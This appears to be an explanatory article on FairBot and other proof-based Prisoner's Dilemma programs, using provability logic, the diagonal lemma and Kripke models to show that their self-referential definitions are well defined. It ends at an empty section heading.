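# Are FairBot and Other Proof-Based Cooperating Programs Well Defined? Provability Logic and Modal Bots

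## What are FairBot and its relatives, and why might their definitions be suspect?

FairBot is a program for playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program whose source code it can read. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. It belongs to the study of program equilibrium, a branch of game theory in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The idea developed in posts on the web forum LessWrong from 2010 onwards, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave it its standard form in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Some readers have doubted whether FairBot's description defines a program at all, because it mentions FairBot and covers opponents that may also reason about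 FairBot.

### The game with source code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
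| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A defector gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating. The game is played only once, so neither can punish the other in a later round.

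*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2013 LessWrong post by LaVictoire that announced the paper, describes a contest in which each entrant writes a program that takes one input and returns C or D. Program X receives the source code of program Y as its input, Y receives the source code of X, and each entrant collects the winnings of their own program. Two very simple entries, CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore their input and always return C and D respectively.

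In the 1980s, the economists R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard independently described a program that compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz and his co-authors call it CliqueBot. Against CliqueBot, an exact copy earns 2 and any other program earns at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium, because neither entrant can do better by submitting something else. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which means it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

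Its weakness is that it compares programs letter by letter. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) notes that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory. The two programs would therefore have failed each other's test. A defector can exploit a looser textual test. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), on program equilibrium, the host recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a certain string of characters, which a defector could also include.

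A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. But if both programs do this, X runs Y, which runs X, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

FairBot looks for a proof about the opponent's behaviour instead of running it. In pseudocode:

```
FairBot
Input:  source code of the agent X
Output: C or D

if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot" then
    return C
else
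    return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, the proof system FairBot searches in. Vladimir Slepnev described a precursor of FairBot in *AI cooperation in practice*, which he posted on LessWrong in 2010 under the name cousin_it. His program A checks all proofs up to an astronomically large size and cooperates if it finds a proof that A and its opponent B return the same value. He warned that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his argument might be wrong. Slepnev's program looks for a proof that both players act alike, whereas FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. According to a later LessWrong post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, the two conditions are equivalent. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

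PrudentBot is a stricter relative of FairBot. Like FairBot, it cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, but it also requires a proof, in a system slightly stronger than PA, that the opponent defects against DefectBot. This second test keeps PrudentBot from cooperating with CooperateBot, which cooperates no matter what. PrudentBot's definition, like FairBot's, contains its own name.

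### Provability inside arithmetic

Judging whether such definitions make sense requires knowing what "PA proves" means and how a proof system for numbers can deal with programs. PA is the standard list of first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction scheme: for any formula A, if A holds of 0, and A holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then A holds of every number.

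None of these axioms mentions programs or proofs, but formulas of arithmetic can refer to them through code numbers, also called Gödel numbers. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so each formula can be assigned its own number. A proof is a finite list of formulas and can be numbered in the same way. Whether the number p codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code number x can be checked mechanically, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation between p and x. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of that formula gives a new one, usually written Prov(x), which is true of exactly the code numbers of PA's theorems. For a sentence φ, □φ abbreviates Prov applied to the code number of φ.

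Barasz and colleagues use the same device to express the players in arithmetic. They define an agent as a formula X with one free variable. Replacing the variable with the code number of another agent Y gives a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if that sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false. CooperateBot can be any formula that holds of every number, such as x = x, and DefectBot can be its negation. Because an agent's action depends only on whether a sentence is true, no program has to run or halt.

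The claim "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, is easy to confuse with the sentence □φ. The first is a statement about PA, made from outside it in ordinary mathematical language, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove. □φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ, but an outside observer may be able to see things about □φ that PA cannot prove. Barasz and colleagues give an example with DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects against any X. An observer who trusts PA concludes that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates with X, but PA cannot prove this itself. Because PA already refutes the statement that DefectBot cooperates, a proof of that statement would yield a contradiction, so ruling out such a proof amounts to proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind never proves its own consistency.

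What PA can prove about its own provability rests on three facts, which the logician Martin Löb isolated in the 1950s and which now bear the name derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them in this form, here with the box:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Condition 1 holds because each proof of φ has a specific code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. The condition applies only to theorems. It does not imply φ → □φ, which fails for any sentence that is true but unprovable. Condition 2 means that PA can combine a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ to get a proof of ψ. Condition 3 is condition 1 formalized within PA.

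If one forgets about numbers and keeps only the behaviour of the box, what remains is GL, the Gödel-Löb provability logic. Its formulas consist of propositional letters, the usual connectives, the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction, and the box. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies together with every formula of these two shapes:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom;
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

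GL has two rules: B follows from A and A → B, and if A is a theorem, so is □A. Condition 3 doesn't need to be an axiom, since GL proves it from Löb's axiom. If we replace the letters in a GL theorem with any sentences of arithmetic and read the box as provability in PA, the result is a theorem of PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete in this respect: if every such reading of a modal formula is a theorem of PA, the formula is a theorem of GL.

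GL omits the axiom □A → A, "whatever is provable is true", because adding it would make the logic inconsistent. One instance of the axiom is □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that PA does not prove a contradiction. If this were a theorem, the second rule would give □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, which together with □⊥ → ⊥ gives ⊥. The inconsistency arises even though every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true if PA proves only truths.

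We can still add the consistency of PA as an axiom, but the result is a new system. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, written ¬□⊥. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, written ¬□□⊥, and in general PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. In all these systems, □ still means provability in PA. PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove this, which is why PrudentBot makes its extra test in PA+1.

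A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, suppose we add to PA the axiom □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, so the enlarged system is also consistent. But it is unsound, because the new axiom is false. A bot that searched for proofs in this system would be relying on a consistent theory that is wrong about what PA can prove.

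### The doubt

In this notation FairBot's rule is an equivalence. Writing FB for FairBot, for every agent X:

[FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

FB appears on both sides of the equivalence that defines it. In a LessWrong comment thread, a reader who had studied provability logic long before found this suspicious and asked whether anyone had formalised the bots. The reader objected that a definition involving the thing defined is not a definition. The reader also asked whether the equivalence is assumed to be true or is provable, and why adding it to GL would not lead to a contradiction.

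Others replied that programs can contain their own source code, and that impredicative definitions, which pick out an object by quantifying over a totality to which the object belongs, are common in mathematics. The doubter accepted both points and made the complaint more exact. A definition in the strict sense is an abbreviation, a short string that stands for a longer one, and the reader can always put the longer one back. With FairBot this never ends, because the longer string contains the short one. Impredicative definitions, the doubter went on, usually come with a proof that something satisfies them. A mathematician who introduces a function by an equation shows that the equation has a solution, and one who lays down the axioms for groups can exhibit a group. When someone pointed to a Haskell program that works out the results of matches between such bots, the doubter answered that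 it seemed to contain a lot of code and no proofs. The missing item would look something like this:

GL ⊢ ∃f ∀g (f(g) = □g(f))

In words, GL proves that there is an f that, for every g, cooperates with g exactly when g provably cooperates with f. The doubter was unsure whether GL was the right system for this, whether existence was the right thing to ask about, and whether the formula correctly described FairBot.

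GL cannot express the formula because it is a propositional logic, without quantifiers or function symbols. Logicians have studied versions with quantifiers over numbers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these behave much worse, and that no reasonable list of axioms yields all their valid principles. The request therefore needs restating, but it should not be dismissed. Adding □A → A to GL makes it inconsistent, which shows that a small change can break a provability logic, and rules very like FairBot's do go wrong. Removing the box from FairBot's rule gives a bot M that cooperates with X exactly when X cooperates with M. Against an opponent that does the reverse of whatever M does to it, M would have to cooperate exactly when it defects, which is impossible. Against a copy of itself, M cooperates exactly when M cooperates, so either action satisfies the rule. Barasz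 and colleagues raise the same difficulty about an earlier proposal, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, to let each program's action depend on the other's output. In many interesting cases, they say, there are several solutions or none.

The doubt combines several questions that need different kinds of argument. One is whether there is a formula of arithmetic, written out in symbols and without the name "FairBot" in it, for which PA proves the equivalence for each opponent X.

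Even if a formula satisfying the equivalence exists, the equivalence might not determine its behaviour uniquely. When FairBot plays itself, the rule reduces to p ↔ □p, where p is the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". It seems that p could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability.

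If the equivalence is a new axiom, we have to show that PA or GL stays consistent when we add it for all opponents at once, including those designed to cause trouble. No such proof is needed if the equivalence is a theorem about a formula already in the language.

FairBot's action also depends on which sentences are true of the natural numbers, while its rule refers to what PA can prove. Truth and provability agree only as far as PA is trustworthy. Barasz and colleagues assume that PA is sound when they call FairBot unexploitable. LaVictoire, describing a version with a limit on the length of proofs, assumes only that the proof system is consistent.

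A programmer would first ask whether FairBot is computable. The pseudocode has FairBot return D if PA has no proof that X cooperates. But PA has infinitely many proofs, so a program that checks them one by one can never conclude that no such proof exists. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable. Slepnev's original program searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, so it always returns an answer, but it might stop just before reaching the proof it needs.

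## Is FairBot's reference to itself a circular definition?

The rule [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C] is a condition that a formula FB may or may not meet, not a definition of FairBot, and to that extent the doubter was right. But some formula does meet it, and we can write that formula in the symbols of arithmetic without using the name "FairBot". Barasz and colleagues cover this in one sentence that refers the reader to the diagonal lemma, a standard theorem about self-reference in arithmetic. The omitted steps are short, and they also show why the rule is harmless while some very similar rules are not.

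### Definitions and conditions

An abbreviation of the kind the doubter wanted is an explicit definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on definitions, gives the normal form for defining a predicate H:

H(x) =df φ(x)

Here φ must not contain H or any free variable except x. A definition of this form is eliminable, meaning that we can turn any sentence containing H into an equivalent one without it. It is also conservative, meaning that it does not let us prove anything new in the old language. The doubter suspected, in effect, that FairBot's rule was neither eliminable nor conservative.

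A definition can mention the term it defines and still have both properties. In PA we can define exponentiation by two equations:

- m⁰ = 1
- mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m

The second equation uses exponentiation to define exponentiation. Logicians accept it because a theorem of PA shows that the two equations are equivalent to a definition in normal form. It helps that the exponent drops by one at each step, so any calculation reaches 0 and stops. FairBot's rule has no such descent, because what FairBot does against itself depends on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, which is a statement about the same match.

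Some circular rules cannot be repaired. The encyclopedia has an example about a predicate G and three philosophers. Socrates is G. Plato is G exactly if Plato is G, and Aristotle is G exactly if Aristotle is not G. This rule settles the case of Socrates, leaves Plato's open, and makes an impossible demand about Aristotle. We cannot tell which kind of rule we have by noticing that it is circular. We need a proof that something satisfies it. (Whether two solutions of FairBot's rule could behave differently, as with Plato, is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

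### The vicious circle

An older objection to self-reference is to impredicative definitions, which define a thing by referring to a collection that includes it. FairBot's rule is impredicative because it covers every agent, and FairBot is an agent. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell blamed such definitions for the paradoxes found in the foundations of mathematics.

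The best known of these is Russell's own. In the system built by the logician Gottlob Frege, every property determines the set of things that have it. Russell considered the property of not being a member of oneself. The set of elephants has this property, because that set is not an elephant. Frege's system then supplies a set R of all the sets that are not members of themselves. It follows that R is a member of itself exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction. Anyone collecting the members of R has to decide whether to include R before they have finished collecting it.

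Russell proposed to ban the whole pattern with his Vicious-Circle Principle of 1908: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection." He enforced it with a theory of types, which arranges objects in levels and lets a definition quantify only over levels below the object it defines. Barasz and colleagues borrow this idea for bots that consult third parties, as PrudentBot consults DefectBot. They allow a bot to consult only third parties simpler than itself.

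The principle is too broad as a general ban. "The tallest person in the room" refers to everyone in the room, including the person it picks out, and nobody finds it confusing. Mathematicians define the smallest number in a set, or a set's least upper bound, in the same way. The mathematician Hermann Weyl tried to do without such definitions and found the resulting mathematics almost unbearably awkward.

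According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Poincaré’s Philosophy of Mathematics*, Poincaré distinguished definitions that construct an object from definitions that pick out an existing one. A predicativist of his kind objects to an impredicative definition only when it is meant to construct its object, because nobody can build a thing from materials that include the finished thing. Defining someone as "the tallest person in the room" is acceptable because it picks out a person who already exists.

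The collection of agents meets this standard. Agents are formulas, and the grammar of arithmetic generates every formula without mentioning FairBot. If one of them satisfies FairBot's rule, the rule merely picks it out. But there may be no formula that satisfies the rule, just as "the tallest person in the room" picks out nobody if the room is empty, so we still have to produce one that does.

### Building the formula

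In the usual coding schemes, a formula's code number is larger than any number whose numeral appears in the formula. So we can't define FairBot by writing "PA proves that x cooperates with n", where n is the code number of that same formula. Instead, we put in the code number of a template, along with instructions for computing the finished formula's code number from it.

Write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of a formula A. The construction needs two operations on code numbers:

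- s(a, b) is the code of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for b into the free variable of the formula with code a. So s(⌜X⌝, ⌜Y⌝) is the code of X(Y), the sentence that X cooperates with Y.
- d(y) is the code of the formula we get by putting the numeral for y into the second variable of the formula with code y.

The operation d replaces a variable in a formula with the formula's own code number. For example, if the formula x = y had the code number 500, then d(500) would be the code of the formula x = 500.

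The language of arithmetic can express any operation that a computer can carry out, including both of these. PA has no symbols "s" and "d", so Prov(s(x, b)) abbreviates the longer formula "there is a z such that z results from putting b into x, and Prov(z)". If x does not code a formula with one free variable, we can let s(x, b) be 0 and choose a coding in which 0 codes nothing. FairBot then defects against x, but x is not an agent, so FairBot never plays against it.

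Now define two formulas. The D stands for "diagonal" and has nothing to do with defecting.

D(x, y) := Prov(s(x, d(y)))

FB(x) := D(x, ⌜D⌝)

D is the template, and its second variable is a gap. FB is the result of filling that gap with D's own code number. We can check that FB satisfies FairBot's rule as follows.

1. FB(x) is the formula D(x, ⌜D⌝), by the definition of FB.
2. D(x, ⌜D⌝) is the formula Prov(s(x, d(⌜D⌝))), by the definition of D.
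3. PA ⊢ d(⌜D⌝) = ⌜FB⌝. By the definition of d, d(⌜D⌝) is the code of the formula we get by putting the numeral for ⌜D⌝ into the second variable of D. That formula is D(x, ⌜D⌝), which is FB. The equation concerns two particular numbers, so PA can verify it by calculation.
4. PA ⊢ FB(x) ↔ Prov(s(x, ⌜FB⌝)), from lines 1 to 3.
5. PA ⊢ ∀x [FB(x) ↔ Prov(s(x, ⌜FB⌝))], because line 4 assumes nothing about x.

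For a particular opponent X, PA can also calculate that s(⌜X⌝, ⌜FB⌝) is the code of X(FB). Putting ⌜X⌝ for x in line 5 therefore gives

PA ⊢ [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C],

which is FairBot's rule. X can be any agent at all, including FB.

The same steps work for any formula A(x, y), not just Prov(s(x, y)). With A(x, d(y)) as the template, they produce a formula F for which PA ⊢ ∀x [F(x) ↔ A(x, ⌜F⌝)]. This is a version of the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* proves the more familiar version, without the variable x: for every formula A(y), there is a sentence G such that PA ⊢ G ↔ A(⌜G⌝). Gödel used one instance of it in 1931 for his incompleteness theorems, and Rudolf Carnap published a general form in 1934.

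The other self-referring bots come from the same lemma. For CliqueBot, A(x, y) is x = y, and the lemma gives a formula true only of its own code number. For PrudentBot, A(x, y) is the conjunction of Prov(s(x, y)) and the condition that PA+1 proves that x defects against DefectBot. The second condition doesn't involve y, so it adds no further self-reference.

### What the construction settles

FB is an ordinary finite formula. Its definition is in normal form, with "FB" on the left and only symbols of arithmetic on the right once we write out D, s, d and Prov. The right side includes a very large numeral, the code number of D, but D does not contain FB. We can therefore eliminate "FB" by replacing it once with the longer string it stands for, so the definition is not circular.

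FairBot's rule is a theorem of PA about a formula already in PA's language. Because it is not a new axiom, it doesn't change what PA can prove. So if PA is consistent, the rule cannot lead to a contradiction, whichever opponent FairBot faces.

We can test FairBot's definition against an opponent designed to cause trouble. Let R be an agent that ignores its input and cooperates exactly when FairBot defects against R. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a formula exists. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with R". FairBot's rule then becomes p ↔ □¬p. Suppose PA proved ¬p. Then PA would also prove □¬p, and from that p, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬p, so □¬p is false and so is p. This means FairBot defects and R cooperates, which satisfies both rules.

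This opponent defeated the bot M of the previous section, whose rule is FairBot's without the box. The attempt to build M fails at its template, which would have to be True(s(x, d(y))), where True(z) is a formula that holds of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic contains no such formula. If it did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence G that is true exactly when ¬True(⌜G⌝) is true, and so exactly when G is not true. FairBot's template exists because the box replaces truth with provability, which arithmetic can express because proofs can be checked mechanically.

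FB's definition avoids the vicious circle because its quantifiers range over natural numbers, not agents. They have the form "there is a number that codes a proof of this" or "there is a number that results from that substitution". The opponent is a free variable in FB, and "for every opponent" appears only in line 5, which is a theorem about FB and not part of its definition. Predicativists in the tradition of Poincaré and Weyl accept the natural numbers, so they have no reason to reject FB.

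A stricter critic could object that the natural numbers themselves are defined circularly. One common definition says that something is a natural number if it belongs to every class that contains 0 and is closed under adding one. This quantifies over all classes, including the class of natural numbers, and Russell counted it among the vicious circles. The objection would apply to all of arithmetic, not to FairBot in particular. The construction also works in Robinson arithmetic, a weak system with no induction scheme. PA needs induction only later, to prove general facts about provability such as derivability condition 3.

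One might still wonder whether the self-reference does any work, since we could give a bot a fixed copy of some other bot's code instead. Barasz and colleagues describe such a bot, which they call JustBot. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. With FB in hand, we can define it without any diagonal step:

JB(x) := Prov(s(x, ⌜FB⌝))

By line 5, PA proves that JB and FB take the same action against every opponent. But they are different formulas with different code numbers, so an opponent can treat them differently. For example, an agent might cooperate with the exact code of FB and defect against everything else. PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, but the agent defects against JustBot. FairBot avoids this because the code number in its rule is its own, so the proof it requires is about the match it is actually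 playing.

### The request for a proof in GL

GL has no quantifiers or function symbols, so it cannot express the doubter's formula, ∃f ∀g (f(g) = □g(f)). In GL we can write p ↔ □q, where p stands for "FairBot cooperates with X" and q for "X cooperates with FairBot". But p and q are single letters with no internal structure, so GL cannot express that they involve the same two agents in opposite roles.

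What the construction proves instead is this statement about PA:

There is a formula FB such that PA ⊢ ∀x [FB(x) ↔ Prov(s(x, ⌜FB⌝))].

The doubter's "for all g" has become ∀x, a quantifier over code numbers inside PA. Barasz and colleagues' general definition of a modal agent requires only a separate theorem for each opponent, which is weaker, because a system can prove every instance of a statement without proving the general statement. If PA is consistent, for example, then for each number n it proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction. It does not prove that this holds for all n, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

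We prove the doubter's "there is an f" outside PA, by writing the formula down. We cannot simply move the statement inside PA, because if f is a variable, "f(g)" has to mean that the sentence with code s(f, g) is true, and by Tarski's theorem arithmetic cannot express this for all sentences. The right-hand side is not a problem, because □g(f) becomes Prov(s(g, f)), an ordinary formula with two variables.

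However, arithmetic can express truth for some restricted classes of sentences. One such class consists of sentences of the form "there is a number with property P", where P is something that a computer can check. Each sentence FB(X) is equivalent to a sentence of this form, since it amounts to the existence of a certain proof. If True₁ is a truth formula for this class, then

PA ⊢ ∃f ∀g [True₁(s(f, g)) ↔ Prov(s(g, f))],

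with f = ⌜FB⌝ as the example. This is about as close to the doubter's formula as arithmetic allows.

Once we have FB, we can use GL. PA proves p ↔ □q for the two sentences about a given match, so we can take p ↔ □q as a premise and use GL to work out what follows. The premise must stay restricted to these two letters, because GL's axioms are patterns, and every formula that fits a pattern counts as an axiom. If we added A ↔ □B as a new pattern, one of its instances would be ⊥ ↔ □⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology. GL proves □⊤, so the enlarged logic would prove ⊥. The doubter was therefore right to worry about adding the rule to GL if "adding" means making it a new axiom pattern, which is one natural reading.

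### FairBot as a program

Programmers meet the same puzzle when they ask how a program can contain its own source code. A program that prints its own source code is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with the template's own text, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the two lines above. The template corresponds to D, and filling the gap corresponds to the operation d.

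The general result is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938. Write {e}(x) for the output of the program with code number e on input x. The theorem states that for every computable function f(e, x), there is a program z such that, for every x,

{z}(x) = f(z, x).

In practice, a programmer can write a program as if it had access to its own code number, and the theorem guarantees a real program that behaves in that way. Moschovakis, in *Kleene’s Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short paper about something else. The proof relies on an operation S that fixes the first input of a two-input program, so that {S(m, y)}(x) = {m}(y, x). Let e be a program that, given m and x, computes f(S(m, m), x), and let z be S(e, e). Then

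{z}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

The step from m to S(m, m) fixes one input of a program as the program's own code, just as d does for formulas.

To get FairBot, let f(e, x) check every proof up to some fixed length and return C if one of them proves that program x returns C on input e, and D otherwise. The theorem then gives a program z that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with z. As in Slepnev's program, the fixed length ensures that z always returns an answer.

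The recursion theorem alone doesn't ensure that the program returns a move. Suppose f(e, x) instead runs program e on input x and returns the opposite move. The theorem still supplies a program z, but z never returns anything, because if it returned C it would have to return D. One commenter in the doubter's thread suggested that FairBot might also never halt, and said that such a program is not a proper agent. The version with a limited search avoids this problem because it treats its own code and its opponent's only as text in the statement it is trying to prove, and never runs either.

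Logicians routinely use this kind of self-reference. Solovay used it in his proof that GL is complete, where he defined a function using its own code number. Moschovakis reports that Solovay dismissed the difficulty in one sentence: "The apparent circularity is handled, using the recursion theorem, in the usual way."

The rules of the tournament can even make self-reproducing code unnecessary. Suppose that each entry takes two inputs and that the organiser always supplies the entry's own code as the first and the opponent's code as the second. FairBot is then:

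```
Input:  own code m, opponent's code x
Output: C or D

if PA proves "program x, given x and m, returns C" then
    return C
else
    return D
```

This program contains neither the name "FairBot" nor FairBot's code number. In arithmetic, the agents become formulas with two free variables, and FairBot becomes a formula T(m, x) that holds when PA proves the sentence we get by substituting x and m, in that order, into the formula with code x. When the organiser substitutes ⌜T⌝ for m, we get the familiar rule that T cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with T. The organiser's substitution replaces the step that used the diagonal lemma, so an entrant can submit FairBot without writing a quine.

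## When does a statement about its own provability have exactly one solution?

The formula FB satisfies FairBot's rule, but satisfying a rule does not always determine how a formula behaves. When FairBot plays against itself, the equation is p ↔ □p. If this equation had both provable and refutable solutions, the outcome would depend on which one the diagonal lemma produced.

A solution of such an equation is a sentence of arithmetic φ such that PA proves the equation when φ takes the place of p. Assuming that PA is consistent, four short equations show what can happen:

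| Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬p | none |
| p ↔ p | every sentence |
| p ↔ □p | one: ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | one: ¬□⊥ |

"Exactly one solution" means one up to provable equivalence. The sentences 0 = 0 and 1 = 1 both solve p ↔ □p, but PA proves they are equivalent, so they count as the same solution, written ⊤.

The entry for p ↔ □p excludes false, unprovable sentences such as 0 = 1 because a solution must make the equivalence provable in PA, not just true. If PA is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so the equivalence 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1) is true. But PA cannot prove this equivalence. PA refutes 0 = 1, so if it also proved the equivalence, it would prove ¬□(0 = 1), which amounts to its own consistency. FB meets the condition because PA proves FB's rule.

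In both equations with exactly one solution, p occurs only inside a box. Logicians call a formula modalized in p when every occurrence of p lies inside a box, and this condition guarantees exactly one solution. We can see why most easily by calculating the values of p on a kind of diagram.

### Kripke models

A Kripke model consists of a set of points called worlds, a relation between worlds, and a truth value for each letter at each world. If the relation holds from w to v, logicians say that w sees v. At each world, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual, and □φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that w sees.

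Models of GL must meet two conditions:

- The relation is transitive: if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u.
- There is no infinite path in which w₁ sees w₂, w₂ sees w₃, and so on forever.

The second condition rules out a world that sees itself, since a path could then stay at that world forever. It also means that every path eventually reaches a world that sees no worlds. At such a world every formula of the form □φ is true, including □⊥, because the world sees no world where φ could fail.

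These conditions make Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, true at every world. Suppose □A is false at w. Then w sees a world where A is false. If that world sees another where A is false, we move there and continue for as long as possible. The path must end at a world v where A is false but true at every world v sees. So □A is true at v, which makes □A → A false there. By transitivity w sees v, so □(□A → A) is false at w, and the axiom holds at w.

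Conversely, any formula that holds at every world of every such model is a theorem of GL. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krister Segerberg proved this in 1971 without knowing that GL was connected to arithmetic, and de Jongh and Kripke found it independently. Finite models are enough, so we can establish a theorem of GL by reasoning about finite diagrams.

Worlds where □⊥ is true matter to arithmetic, even though □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, because PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ if it is consistent. A formula that fails only at such worlds is not a theorem of GL, even if every arithmetic sentence of that form is true.

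### Calculating the values of p

Suppose that φ(p) is modalized in p and that p ↔ φ(p) holds at every world of a model. The value of φ(p) at a world w depends on p only at the worlds that w sees. A formula such as □□p depends on p at worlds two steps from w, but transitivity ensures that w sees those worlds too.

At a world that sees no worlds, every boxed part of φ(p) is true whatever p is. This fixes the value of φ(p) there, and p must have the same value. Once p is settled at these worlds, it is also settled at worlds that see only them, and so on through the model.

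The general argument resembles the one for Löb's axiom. Suppose two assignments of values both satisfy the equation and agree on every letter except possibly p. If they differ at some world, we can start there and keep moving to a visible world where they differ, for as long as there is one. The path must stop at a world w where the assignments differ, although they agree at every world visible from w. Then φ(p) has the same value at w under both assignments, and so does p, which is a contradiction.

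The simplest model for calculation is a chain of worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which world n sees all smaller numbers. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* works out both boxed equations on this chain:

| World | p, if p ↔ □p | p, if p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | true |

World 0 sees nothing, so □p is true there, and the equation p ↔ □p makes p true too. World 1 sees only world 0, so □p and p are also true at world 1, and the same happens at every later world. The equation p ↔ ¬□p instead makes p false at world 0. Every later world sees world 0, so □p is false and p is true at all of them. This p therefore has the same value as ¬□⊥ at every world.

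We only have to check finitely many rows. On the chain, a formula □D can change only from true to false, because once D fails at some world, □D is false at every later world. If p is the only letter in the equation, the values of its boxed parts at one world determine their values at the next. So if none of them changes from one world to the next, none ever changes again. An equation with n boxes allows at most n changes, so p has the same value at every world from n onward.

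We can turn the finished table into a formula. The formula □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, is true at exactly the worlds below n, so □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at world n on the chain. By combining such formulas, we can express any pattern of truth values that eventually stops changing. For example, the equation p ↔ □¬p describes FairBot's action against an opponent that does the reverse of whatever FairBot does. Its solution is □⊥, because p is true at world 0 and false from world 1 onwards. PA therefore proves that FairBot's cooperation with this opponent is equivalent to PA being inconsistent.

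For these equations, it is enough to consider the chain instead of all finite models. Let the rank of a world be the number of steps in the longest path that starts from it. By transitivity, a world of rank n sees at least one world of each smaller rank and none of rank n or higher. Since the equations contain no letters other than p, it follows that p has the same value at all worlds of the same rank.

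### The sense in which boxed equations are well-founded

FairBot's rule does have a step-by-step descent like the one that makes the definition of exponentiation harmless, but it runs through the worlds. The value of p at a world depends on its values at the worlds visible from there, and every path through visible worlds ends. Mathematicians call a relation with no infinite paths of this kind well-founded, and in this exact sense a boxed equation is a well-founded definition of p's values.

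In *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, van Benthem compares the situation to the Recursion Theorem of set theory. That theorem guarantees that a function exists and is unique if its value at each set depends only on its values at the set's members, their members, and so on. Its proof has the same structure but uses sets instead of worlds.

If a world can see itself, an equation is no longer guaranteed to have exactly one solution. Consider a model with a single world that sees only itself. There □p has the same value as p, so p ↔ □p reduces to p ↔ p, which holds whether p is true or false, and p ↔ ¬□p reduces to p ↔ ¬p, which can't hold. Löb's axiom also fails in this model, because if A is false, then □A → A and □(□A → A) are true but □A is false. An infinite path also removes the guarantee, even if no world sees itself. If each world on the path sees all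 the later ones, p ↔ □p allows p to be true everywhere or false everywhere.

### The fixed point theorem

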